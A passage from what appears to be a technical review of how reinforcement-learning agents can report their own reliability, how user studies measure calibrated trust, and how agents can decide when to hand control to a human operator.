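An operator deciding whether to give the agent a task may need to know only whether the result is likely to be good enough. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework meant to assess this, called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. Its five factors cover whether the system has correctly interpreted what the user wants, whether its model of the world is accurate, whether its planning method is good enough, whether the likely outcomes are acceptable, and how similar tasks have gone before. So far, Israelsen and colleagues have worked out detailed calculations only for the planning method and the outcomes.

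To assess outcomes, the system simulates the task many times and compares each total reward $z$ with $z^*$, the lowest total the user would accept. Let $U$ be the average amount by which runs exceed $z^*$, counting the others as zero, and let $L$ be the average shortfall, calculated in the same way. In its simplest form, the score is

$$I_O = \frac{U-L}{U+L}$$

The score runs from −1, when every run falls short of the standard, to 1, when every run exceeds it. In one of the paper's examples, the result is equally likely to be −5 or +25, and the standard, $z^*$, is 0. $U$ is 12.5 and $L$ is 2.5, so the score is $10/15$, or about 0.67.

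The score depends heavily on the user's standard. Suppose an Amidar agent earns 80 points in nine simulated games out of ten and nothing in the other. If the user would accept 60 points, $U$ is 18, $L$ is 6, and the score is 0.5. If the user needs 75, the same agent's score falls to −0.25.

In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) converted numerical scores to points on a rating scale before showing them to users. Choosing the words for such a scale is hard. Israelsen and colleagues interpret the 0.67 in their example as meaning that the system is fairly likely to exceed the standard, but its chance of doing so is 50%. The score is high because the possible gain is five times the possible loss. A 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 19.8 would also score 0.67, and an operator who can't tolerate a large loss would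 want to know which of the two gambles the score described. A better report would give the chance of falling short and the size of the likely shortfall.

The forecast can also be wrong, because it usually comes from the system's own model of the task. If that model omits a danger, the simulations will omit it too. Israelsen and colleagues suggest using the other factors as a check, so that an operator who has reason to doubt the model knows to doubt the forecast too. The factors can also help explain an unfavorable forecast. In one of their tests, a delivery truck had to reach its destination without being caught by a motorcycle gang. When the planning program stopped before it found a good route, the outcome score was correctly −1, but an operator who saw only this score might have blamed the roads instead of the program.

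The framework mainly assesses a task before it starts. The system can repeat the assessment during the task if its model assigns a very low probability to what has happened, although this won't help if the model overestimates how likely those events are.

Israelsen and colleagues recommend checking such forecasts against results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If an agent predicts a 90% chance of success in each of ten games and succeeds in six, its Brier score is 0.33. If it predicts 60% and succeeds in six, its score is 0.24. The agent plays equally well in both cases, but its forecasts are more useful in the second.

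### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn measurements into fluent text and answer follow-up questions. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) cites studies in which people preferred text to graphics regardless of expertise, but also evidence that text can make people rely too much on AI. The system it presents lets users ask about an agent's policy in ordinary language. *TalkToAgent* uses five language-model components, including one that matches each question to an explanation tool and another that puts the tool's results into words. Its answers are therefore based on calculations, but they can still include claims the calculations don't support.

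*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a language model has too little information to explain an agent's behavior. In its simulated rescue mission, one agent clears rubble and another treats victims. Some agents did this as soon as they found rubble or victims, while others explored every room first. The researchers picked moments when both strategies would lead to the same move and asked GPT-4 to explain it.

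When the agents explored first and GPT-4 received only examples of their states and actions, it identified the strategy in none of 20 cases. It tended to assume that the agents put the rescue first, as a sensible person might. A similar assumption about an Amidar agent would lead to the explanation that it dodges enemies because it knows they are dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues address this by training a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the agent. They give the language model the tests that led to the current action. If the tree checked only for unexplored rooms and ignored visible rubble, the language model could infer that the agent was exploring. With this information, the model identified the strategy in 18 of the 20 cases, and its explanations contained far fewer invented facts.

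However, a decision tree can reproduce an agent's moves without reproducing how the agent chose them, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a match. They could check the explanations because the agents followed hand-written rules. The method also needs a list of facts about the state, so it wouldn't work directly with an agent that sees only pixels. It's important to check the explanations before users see them, because the 29 people in the study couldn't reliably spot invented facts.

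*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) summarises an agent's whole policy instead of explaining one move. A program describes 50 games in words, and a language model looks for patterns in the descriptions. Six researchers with experience of training agents reviewed the summaries against videos of the agents. The summaries' average precision was 0.82, with half credit for partly correct statements. The reviewers all rejected the statement that an agent often checked for walls in its path and on neighbouring tiles.

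This test checks whether a summary fits the agent's visible behaviour, which is weak evidence for claims about what the agent has learned. One summary described an agent that avoided lava as "demonstrating awareness of environmental hazards", but an agent that had memorised a safe route would look the same in a video. The games also came from the agent's usual environment, so the summaries can't be used to predict how it would play elsewhere.

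*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) uses a stricter standard, by which an explanation is faithful if the factors it presents as influential are the ones that influenced the decision. The paper tests language models' explanations of their own answers by changing a factor in the question and measuring the effect on the answer. What-if tests can check explanations of a game-playing agent against the same standard.

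The simplest safeguard for statements about reliability is to have an ordinary program write the main sentence from a fixed template, filling in the DNTS, the expected points and any simulation result. A language model could then answer questions about that sentence, while another program checks every number in the answers against the game's records. But text that matches the measurements can still be wrong about the agent. If the network ignores a missing key, the DNTS will be low, and the program will write "This position is familiar" even though the agent is about to fail.

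### Choosing between the designs

| Design | When it is available | Form | What it covers | Does it show that its own estimate may be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar interface | During play, if a simulator can finish the game first | Graph, colours and sentences | The current state and altered versions of it | Partly: it shows the error in the agent's prediction, but no margin of error for its own readings |
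| StarCraft II review | After the game | Graph and sentences | Each action in a recorded game | Partly: it shows how well the agent predicted its performance, but not how certain the named causes are |
| IxDRL | During play or afterwards | Numbers and graphs | Each step, with averages for the whole task | Partly: familiarity can reveal a lack of experience |
| Machine self-confidence | Mainly before the task, with possible updates | Number or rating | The whole task from a given start | Partly: other factors can cast doubt on the forecast |
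| Zhang and colleagues' explanations | On request | Words | One action | No |
| Admoni and colleagues' summaries | After a set of games | Words | The whole policy | No |

An operator could use a forecast before handing over the task, a short warning during play, and a detailed review afterwards. During play, a few plain words are probably more useful than a graph, as long as the operator can look up the numbers behind them.

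The last column is the weakest part of every design. It could be improved by showing how often similar readings were right before, for example: "In 40 earlier positions with readings like this, the agent earned at least half of what it expected 31 times." The operator could then judge both the agent's record and the amount of evidence behind it. If there were no comparable positions, the display should show that instead of a percentage.

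## What user studies found

A reliability display works if it leads people to calibrated trust, meaning they trust the agent where it does well and distrust it where it does badly. People over-rely on the agent when they hand over tasks it will fail, and under-rely on it when they keep tasks it would have done better than they did.

An average level of trust doesn't show whether trust is calibrated. Suppose an agent plays well in 70 of 100 states, and two operators each hand over control in 70 states. One hands over in exactly the 70 states where the agent plays well, so all 100 decisions are good. The other picks states at random and, on average, hands over in 49 of the states where the agent plays well and keeps control in 9 of the 30 where the agent plays badly, which makes 58 good decisions. Both might answer "70%" on a questionnaire that asks how much they trust the agent.

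### Measuring more than opinions

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that ratings of confidence or understanding show only users' opinions of an explanation. They want researchers to also measure what users can do with it.

The measures that matter most to an operator are how well people predict the agent's behaviour, whether they delegate to it at the right times, and how well the person and agent perform together. Prediction is the easiest to test, but people may predict a failure and still not act on it. Delegation is closer to the operator's job, but the right choice also depends on how well the person would do alone. Joint performance measures the final result, but a skilled player can get a good score even when the display is poor.

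*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows how little ratings can reveal. The study trained DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life quickly. It showed 100 people game screens with explanations of an agent's decisions and asked which goal the agent was pursuing.

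| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Participants who saw the reward forecast identified the agent's goal more often than the 25% expected from random guessing, mainly because only the agent trying to lose a life expected negative rewards. They identified that goal 50.5% of the time but were close to chance on the other three. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

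Participants were generally overconfident. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation and how easy they found the task with it did not correlate with their accuracy. When the explanation described the next action, more confident participants were less accurate. A designer who used such ratings to choose a display could easily pick one that gives people no information about the agent's goal.

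### The Amidar study

Druce and colleagues tested their Amidar interface on 18 people. One group saw the graph, written statements and what-if panel, while the other watched the game without explanations. Everyone watched 36 video sequences of three agents and then answered questionnaires on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also looked at 36 still images from the game and predicted how well each agent would do.

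| Measure | With explanations | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.32 | 2.60 | .058 |
| Acceptance | 4.02 | 2.67 | .03 |

The group with explanations predicted the agents' behavior only slightly better. Druce and colleagues acknowledge that users may not have understood the agents significantly better.

According to the paper's abstract, the increases in trust and acceptance were both statistically significant, but according to its results section, the increase in trust was not. The results section is right by the usual threshold of .05, since the reported p-value is .058. That value matches a one-sided test, which counts only an increase as evidence. The usual two-sided test would give a higher p-value, about .12, for the reported statistics.

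Acceptance differed significantly between the groups, but the acceptance questions were about the interface. One asked whether it would be a useful aid in understanding how the agent would perform in different conditions. The comparison group's display had no such aid, so their lower ratings are unsurprising. The result shows that people preferred the fuller interface, but not that they made better decisions with it.

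Participants who received explanations also had about 15 minutes of training, while the others had less than five. The extra attention could have raised their ratings even if the graph had no effect. Participants attended in groups of up to four, all with the same interface, so people in the same session may have influenced each other's answers. This makes the sample less informative than 18 separate sessions would be.

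Even a clear rise in trust would have been hard to interpret. The trust score averages participants' agreement with eight statements, including one that the agent performs well and another that the participant can judge when to trust it. Someone who has learned that the agent fails on altered boards should agree less with the first statement and more with the second. These changes could cancel out, so the score might not show that the participant had learned what the interface was meant to teach. Higher trust in a brittle agent is good only if it is limited to the states where the agent works, and the study didn't measure whether it was.

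### Choosing when to use an agent in StarCraft II

The later StarCraft II study was a better test because participants had to decide when to use the agent. Druce and colleagues recruited people with 50 to 100 hours of experience in the game. During each wave of enemies, players earned up to 200 points for surviving marines and up to 100 for the health of a supply depot. They played first without the agent, then with it, and finally with it after studying explanations from CAMEL, the causal model.

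The explanations improved participants' understanding of the agent, their results when playing with it, and their choices about when to use it. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. But the explanations always came last, so practice could also have contributed to the gains.

An experimenter also taught participants to use the interface, and participants read explanations aloud, reflected on what they meant, and saw contrasting examples of good and bad play. The study is therefore evidence for explanations combined with coaching. This fits the intended use, since Charles River Analytics' *From Tools to Trusted Teammates* describes CAMEL as a way to train people before they work with an agent.

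#### The faults followed rules

The researchers had deliberately made the agent fail in about a third of the waves. One rule made it fail when an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The agent's marines would then stop attacking and walk towards the enemies. After seeing the explanations, players learned to prevent failures as well as expect them. They often used their own marines to draw enemies out of the area that triggered the fault.

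These faults suited the explanations unusually well. The rules that triggered them combined the position, health and number of units, and CAMEL describes the game in similar terms. The same conditions also produced the same failure each time, so a person could learn the rule from a few examples.

The StarCraft II results show that people can learn and use an agent's regular weakness when someone explains it well, but not that explanations would help with an agent that fails irregularly. Natural failures of generalisation, like those of the Amidar agent, may not follow any rule that a person could use.

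#### Wrong ideas that persisted

Many participants misunderstood the agent in ways that were hard to correct. Some saw a few bad failures, called it "terrible" and were reluctant to use it at all, although it played well in about two thirds of the waves. Druce and colleagues suggest that commercial games had led these participants to expect computer players to work almost all the time.

Others understood the explanations but rejected them because a person would never fail that way. This is a serious problem for any display of an agent's limits, because a correct statement can seem absurd. A rule about an odd number of marines sounds like a mistake in the explanation unless the user already knows that agents can fail for such reasons.

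Participants also described the agent as if it were human, saying that it was "scared of the big enemies" or got overwhelmed. They told elaborate stories about tactics to explain even simple behaviour, such as attacking the nearest enemy. These stories could lead to bad decisions. For example, a player who thinks the agent is afraid of large enemies may keep it away from them, even if the real trigger is the number of marines.

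Warning people about the agent's abilities beforehand helped, but did not remove these mistaken ideas. Druce and colleagues found that contrasting examples and consistent explanations in the language of the game helped correct them. They also suggest that a simpler, more predictable agent may make a better teammate than a more capable one, because its partner can learn when to rely on it.

### More explanation can make prediction harder

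*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared different amounts of explanation in a study of 124 people at Oregon State University. None had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. They watched an agent control a tank surrounded by four areas. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to choose one area to attack.

One group of participants saw saliency maps, a second saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. The reward bars split the agent's predicted score into six parts, such as points for destroying enemy forts and losses for damaging friendly ones. Participants predicted each attack before seeing it and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against the agent's actual aims and preferences.

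Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = .005). But they were not consistently better at predicting what it would do. At three of the 14 decisions, they did worst of all four groups and the control group did best. At one of these, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to consider many more factors. No group's predictions became more accurate during the session.

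People who saw the combined explanations also took longer, and ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports that people who saw reward bars found the explanations significantly more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps did. Participants had at least eight minutes for each decision, which an operator in a fast game would not have.

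The study also showed that errors in an agent's value estimates are hard to spot. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random. It no longer made random moves, but its predictions still included heavy losses from such accidents. The reward bars showed these losses even for attacks on enemies, yet only eight people noticed the problem, all of whom had seen the bars. Showing people an agent's predictions is therefore not enough to make them notice errors. A display that compares predictions with actual returns would at least make the error visible.

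#### Finding flaws that nobody planted

The Oregon State group later studied whether a fixed review procedure would help people use explanations. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which people discuss what was supposed to happen, what actually happened and why. In their version, participants predict what should happen in the next few rounds, watch those rounds, explain the result and suggest how the agent could improve.

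Dodge and colleagues tested this procedure on a StarCraft II agent that plans by searching through possible future states. Experienced players without an AI background looked for naturally occurring flaws in the agent's reasoning. They all had the same explanations, but only some followed the procedure. Those who did had significantly better precision (a larger share of the flaws they reported were real) and recall (they found more of the real flaws).

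This is useful evidence alongside the CAMEL study because nobody had designed the flaws to fit the explanations. However, the search tree showed people what the agent predicted would happen, and a DQN agent produces no such record. Finding a flaw in a replay is also different from recognising during a game that the agent is about to fail.

### Reports of machine self-confidence

Studies of machine self-confidence test the operator's decision more directly. In one described by Israelsen and colleagues, 255 people supervised simulated trips by the delivery truck that has to evade a motorcycle gang. They saw a map for each delivery and decided whether to approve or cancel it. Some also saw a forecast of the outcome, some a rating of the planning program, and some both, while a control group saw neither.

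Participants earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck, and lost a little if they cancelled. People who saw both reports did significantly better than the other groups. Their reported trust was only slightly higher, but Israelsen and colleagues think this shows it was reasonably well calibrated, because the deliveries were difficult.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. They could drive it themselves, let it drive, or abandon the task. Before some tasks, they saw a rating of the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". This rating came from 100 simulations of the task for some participants and was random for others.

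Participants failed significantly less often with the simulation-based reports than with no report. They also abandoned more tasks, which could be a sensible response. Each task started with a bonus of 5 points, and participants lost all 5 if they failed or 3 if they gave up. Ignoring the small penalty for driving by hand, someone with less than a 40% chance of success would do better to give up and keep 2 points.

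These reports did not significantly raise people's trust ratings. But people rated robots that drove well about one standard deviation higher than robots that often moved at random. Their ratings therefore depended mostly on what they saw the robot do. The reports did affect people's decisions, so a study that measured only trust ratings would have missed most of the benefit.

Conlon and colleagues also propose a measure of trust based on who does the driving:

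$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{person}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{person}}}$$

where $a_{\text{robot}}$ and $a_{\text{person}}$ are the numbers of moves each makes. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person 10, the result is 0.5. A high value is not good in itself. It indicates calibrated trust only if it is high on tasks the robot can handle and low on the rest. Conlon and colleagues conclude that the reports did align people's trust with the robot's ability.

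The test that found fewer failures compared simulation-based reports with no reports, but not with random ones, so it doesn't show whether accurate information helped or whether any message that made people more careful would have had the same effect.

Both studies also used planning programs with a model of the task, which made it easy to simulate the outcome in advance. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that such forecasts are much harder to make for agents that learn without a model, such as DQN.

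### Judging whether an agent is safe

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. One kind of explanation gave the agent's expected reward and risk in particular states, and another summarised its whole policy in a graph. The xSRL method adds the reward and risk estimates to that graph.

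The study had 270 participants in nine groups, one for each combination of three explanations and three methods of protecting the agent. Participants watched videos and answered questions about what the agent would do when risk was high, why it acted as it did, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct about unprotected agents | Correct about protected agents |
|---|---|---|
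| Reward and risk in particular states | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph of the policy | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both combined (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues' conclusion that the combined explanation works best holds only for the protected agents, where it beat the plain graph by about ten answers out of 270. For the unprotected agents, which people most need to understand, adding the risk estimates to the graph did not change the average.

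The combined explanation also had no clear advantage when participants chose the safer of two agents. Averaged over the three methods of protection, about 81% chose correctly with xSRL, 84% with the plain graph and 70% with the estimates alone. Every group received some explanation, so it is unclear how many would have chosen correctly from the videos alone. Choosing the safer agent also doesn't show that participants could tell when a particular agent was about to become unsafe.

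### When explanations make people rely on mistakes

A convincing explanation can increase trust even when the AI is wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on language models' answers, both correct and incorrect. It also describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not prevent this drop or help clinicians notice the bias, though the figure doesn't show that they made the drop worse.

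A similar problem could affect game-playing agents, as the increased trust in the failing coffee-making robot suggests.

Supporters of reliability displays can argue that showing an agent's limits is different from justifying its actions. A justification such as "The agent turned left to avoid an enemy" gives the operator a reason to accept the move, but a system may produce an equally plausible sentence for a bad move. A reliability display could instead show the message "This position is very unusual, and the agent earns no points in simulation," so the operator has a reason to take over. If such a display works, operators should trust the agent less in some states. Afroogh and colleagues similarly note that a loss of trust after an explanation can be a success if people learn when not to rely on the system.

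The reply is reasonable, but people still have to use the information well. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK, using skin-lesion images rather than games. For each of 15 images, participants saw an AI's melanoma score, a saliency map and a reliability score. The reliability score is broadly similar to the DNTS because it compares the network's internal response to an image with its responses to similar training images.

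Each group received a different introduction to the system. Some people saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both, while others saw no examples. One group saw both kinds and also learned that small changes to an image, such as rotation or blurring, could greatly change the AI's output. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between people's trust ratings and the AI's actual performance on the images they had seen.

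Only the warning about limitations reliably affected how well people's ratings of individual predictions were calibrated, and even this effect was inconsistent across performance measures. Seeing more examples made little difference, and calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. Participants hardly distinguished between trusting a prediction and thinking it accurate, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two ratings.

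This result is a reason not to assume that a reliability score will calibrate trust by itself. However, participants did not find out the correct diagnoses, so they had little chance to discover what a low score meant in practice. By contrast, an operator watching an agent play Amidar soon sees whether it earns points or dies. Everyone in the experiment saw the same kind of display during the task, so the experiment can't show whether the display increased or reduced trust. Participants also rated their trust without having to decide whether to let the AI act.

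The self-confidence studies are the best support for the reply, because people who saw forecasts of an agent's performance made better decisions about using it. Researchers could run a similar test with game-playing agents, giving some operators accurate reliability readings, some readings taken from unrelated moments, and some none at all. The agents' weaknesses would need to be natural rather than planted, and all the operators would need the same amount of training. If accurate readings led to better handovers and higher joint scores than unrelated ones, the benefit would have to come from the information about the agent in the readings.

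## Deciding when the human should take over

An operator with other work can't watch a reliability display all the time. The system therefore has to use its reliability estimate to decide when to request help, and it has to do so while the operator can still do something useful.

### The handover rule

The basic rule, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives for agents built on language models, is to hand over control when

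$$L_{\text{agent}} > L_{\text{human}} + c$$

Here $L_{\text{agent}}$ is the expected loss if the agent continues, $L_{\text{human}}$ is the expected loss if the person takes over, and $c$ is the loss from interrupting them.

Suppose an Amidar board has 20 points left, and the agent will either collect all of them or get stuck and collect none. The operator plays more slowly and would miss 5 points on average. Taking over also means leaving another task, which is as bad as losing 3 points. If the agent's chance of failure is $q$, its expected loss is $20q$ points, so the operator should take over when $20q > 5 + 3$, or when $q$ is above 40%.

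The system only has an estimate of $q$, and a bad estimate can reverse the decision:

| Estimated chance of failure | True chance | Decision | Expected loss | Expected loss from the opposite decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Agent continues | 2 | 8 |
| 10% | 30% | Agent continues | 6 | 8 |
| 10% | 60% | Agent continues | 12 | 8 |
| 50% | 10% | Operator takes over | 8 | 2 |

The estimate in the second row is badly wrong but does no harm, because both numbers are below 40%. In the third row, an overconfident agent keeps control when it should hand it to the operator. In the last row, an underconfident agent takes up the operator's time and loses points.

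The estimate of the human matters just as much. In the Amidar example, if a tired operator would miss 12 points instead of 5, the threshold rises from 40% to 75%. *PACT* (2026), a method for robots that assist people, uses a simpler rule, in which the robot asks for help when the estimated need for it exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for an error. This rule leaves out the operator's own mistakes, so its threshold in the Amidar example would be 3/20, or 15%. Between 15% and 40%, it would interrupt the operator and get a worse result than not asking. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives that when asking carries no penalty and all errors are equally bad, the model should defer if the human is more likely to be right.

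Handing control back also carries a penalty. If it loses 1 point, the operator should return control only when $20q + 1 < 5$, or $q$ is below 20%. Between 20% and 40%, whoever has control should keep it, which prevents small changes in the estimate from repeatedly switching control. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes such switching penalties in its model, where a person can override the robot without its agreement, but a person in control gives it up only when both agree.

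None of the measures in the earlier sections gives a value for $q$. We could estimate $q$ from how often the agent failed when a measure gave similar readings, but an agent that plays well in ordinary games has few failures to count.

### Asking a mentor in CoinRun

An agent pursuing the wrong goal is a hard case for any such rule, because it can be confident in its next move even when it is about to earn no reward. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this with a PPO agent that had learned to head for the end of CoinRun levels. They ran it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Its mentor was a second PPO agent that had trained on levels of that kind. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action for one step. The researchers did not deduct reward for asking, but instead compared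 methods that asked equally often.

Five of the signals measured how undecided the policy was: the probability of the most probable action, the probability of the action drawn, the network's raw output for each of those two actions, and the entropy of the whole distribution. Two more came from Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. One version took the game picture as input, and the other took features from the agent's second-to-last layer, similar to those the DNTS uses.

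All seven signals led to better results than no help. But asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat using the five signals based on the agent's actions and roughly matched using the two based on Deep SVDD.

The timing of the requests probably explains this. With the action-based signals, the agent rarely asked for help when it came to the coin and asked most often at the far right wall. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realise there that the coin is missing. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended when the agent reached the wall, so it had no practice at being there with the game still running. Until it reached the wall, it was doing something it had practised thousands of times. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so some came while the mentor could still steer the agent to the coin.

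How often these signals crossed their thresholds also shows how little they reacted to the moved coin. The researchers set the thresholds from play on the training levels, so that 20% of training steps would cross a 20% threshold, for example. On the altered levels, the share of steps that crossed each threshold was almost exactly the same.

To find out how much better the requests could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two further policies directly on the altered levels to choose between the agent's action and the mentor's. A real system couldn't do this, because it would need the unfamiliar levels in advance. Both policies did far better than every other method, and even better than the mentor playing alone, but they asked at very different moments:

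| What the policy received | Asked when the coin was on screen | Asked when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Game picture | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

The policy that worked from the agent's features asked for help mostly near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features don't represent the coin. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, since a policy may fail to use information that is present, but it fits the earlier finding that the coin made no discernible difference to such an agent's value estimate. A detector built on those features can't be relied on to ask for help with the coin. Using the image doesn't fully solve the problem either. The Deep SVDD detector that received the image, in which the coin takes up very few pixels, did barely better than the action-based signals.

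### Passing control in both directions

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a wider test than CoinRun, which is one game with one kind of failure. The test is called YRC-Bench, after the problem of learning to yield and request control. At each step, a coordination policy decides whether a novice or an expert acts, so it has to choose when to end the expert's turn as well as when to start it. The novice has mastered its training tasks and faces harder or altered ones in the test. The expert is absent during training, and the coordination policy never receives information about how the expert chooses its actions.

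Each step under the expert's control subtracts $\alpha \bar R$ from the total reward, where $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If the expert typically earns 10 points in 50 steps, $\bar R$ is 0.2, so with $\alpha = 0.5$, 20 steps of help subtract 2 points. With $\alpha = 1$, a novice that leaves everything to the expert ends up with about zero. The benchmark combines the results for several values of $\alpha$ into one score because the appropriate penalty for help differs between users.

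The study covered 19 environments: three gridworlds, 11 ProcGen games and five tasks in which a robot arm packs, stacks or sorts objects. It compared 23 methods, including fixed rules, random requests, thresholds on the novice's action probabilities, and Deep SVDD with various inputs.

Most of these methods need a threshold, which is hard to choose without the expert or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues choose it by simulating the handover on the training tasks, where the novice stands in for the expert and a deliberately undertrained version stands in for the novice. As a group, the methods tuned this way beat the others in 14 of the 19 environments. This approach requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do in the test, and the researchers left out environments where they couldn't make a suitable stand-in.

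No method was best in more than three environments, and random requests with a tuned probability were again among the strongest. Thresholds on action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep SVDD had done slightly better in the CoinRun study. Designers therefore have to test several methods on their own task.

The best possible result was estimated by training a PPO coordination policy on the test tasks with the expert present. Simple methods came close to this policy's performance in two gridworlds and in the ProcGen game Climber. In the robot-arm tasks, none matched even the policy's weakest version. In a box-packing task, that version scored 0.83 and the best ordinary method scored 0.73. In the other four robot-arm tasks, the gap was between 21% and 40%.

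Danesh and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the simplicity of the methods, most of which compare one score with one threshold. They found that choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test conditions helped little in most environments, while switching to policies trained by PPO helped substantially in 10 environments. But those policies had also been trained on the test tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that training and how much from a more flexible policy.

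The experts in both studies were programs that took over instantly. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for help on people. Its alert policy learned from simulated exploration missions, and the policy's network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add, which correspond to the two sides of the handover rule. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot for three 10-minute sessions while also checking photos of objects it had detected. One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10.

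| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and new progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust rating | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned alerts, the teams explored more and had fewer interruptions. The differences in trust were not significant. Most participants were novices and the study tested only one kind of mission, but it is good evidence that a request policy can help people who are busy with something else.

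### Reassessing only after a surprise

A forecast made before the task can go out of date, while constant updates take time to compute and compete for the operator's attention. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, present a compromise in which the agent revises its stated confidence only when events depart from its predictions:

1. Before the task, simulate it many times, report the confidence in a good outcome, and store the range of predicted states for each step.
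2. At each step, compare the actual state with the stored predictions.
3. If it is too surprising, simulate the rest of the task from the current state and report the new confidence.

The measure of surprise is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one that occurred:

$$\mathrm{SI}(e) = \sum_{x:\,p(x)<p(e)} p(x)$$

A low index means a big surprise, and the threshold for reassessing is 0.05. Suppose a delivery robot predicts a 60% chance of seeing no craters at step 12, a 30% chance of seeing one, an 8% chance of two and a 2% chance of three. If it sees one crater, the index is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 and the robot carries on. If it sees two, the index is 0.02 and the robot reassesses.

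In a simulated delivery task, the agent chose the destination it was most confident of reaching. Event-triggered reassessment made no difference when the map was accurate, but when the obstacles moved after 10 steps, it led to significantly more deliveries than a single assessment at the start. The agent's stated confidence also rose when the researchers removed obstacles, so the method can give an operator a reason to hand control back to the agent.

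A follow-up paper, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), compared different thresholds for triggering a reassessment with reassessment at every step, which a continuous display would need. Checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds, but a full reassessment took 46 seconds because it ran 10 detailed simulations. More frequent reassessment tracked the robot's prospects more closely but took up more of the task time.

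The main drawback of event-triggered reports is that when none arrives, the operator can't tell whether all is well or a change affected something the check doesn't cover. A continuous display at least lets the operator notice a slow decline. A sensible combination would keep the last stated confidence on the screen, with the time of the assessment, and draw attention to it only when it changes.

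This approach improves on the signals in the CoinRun study because it forecasts the result of the task instead of measuring how undecided the agent is. If the simulator includes the moved coin and the real scoring, every simulated run will end with no points, so the first report will be a warning. The forecast also separates harmless surprises from serious ones. But if the simulator leaves out the change, the forecast will stay wrong even after a surprise, until the robot or a person adds the change to the simulator.

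### Recognising a problem and recovering from it

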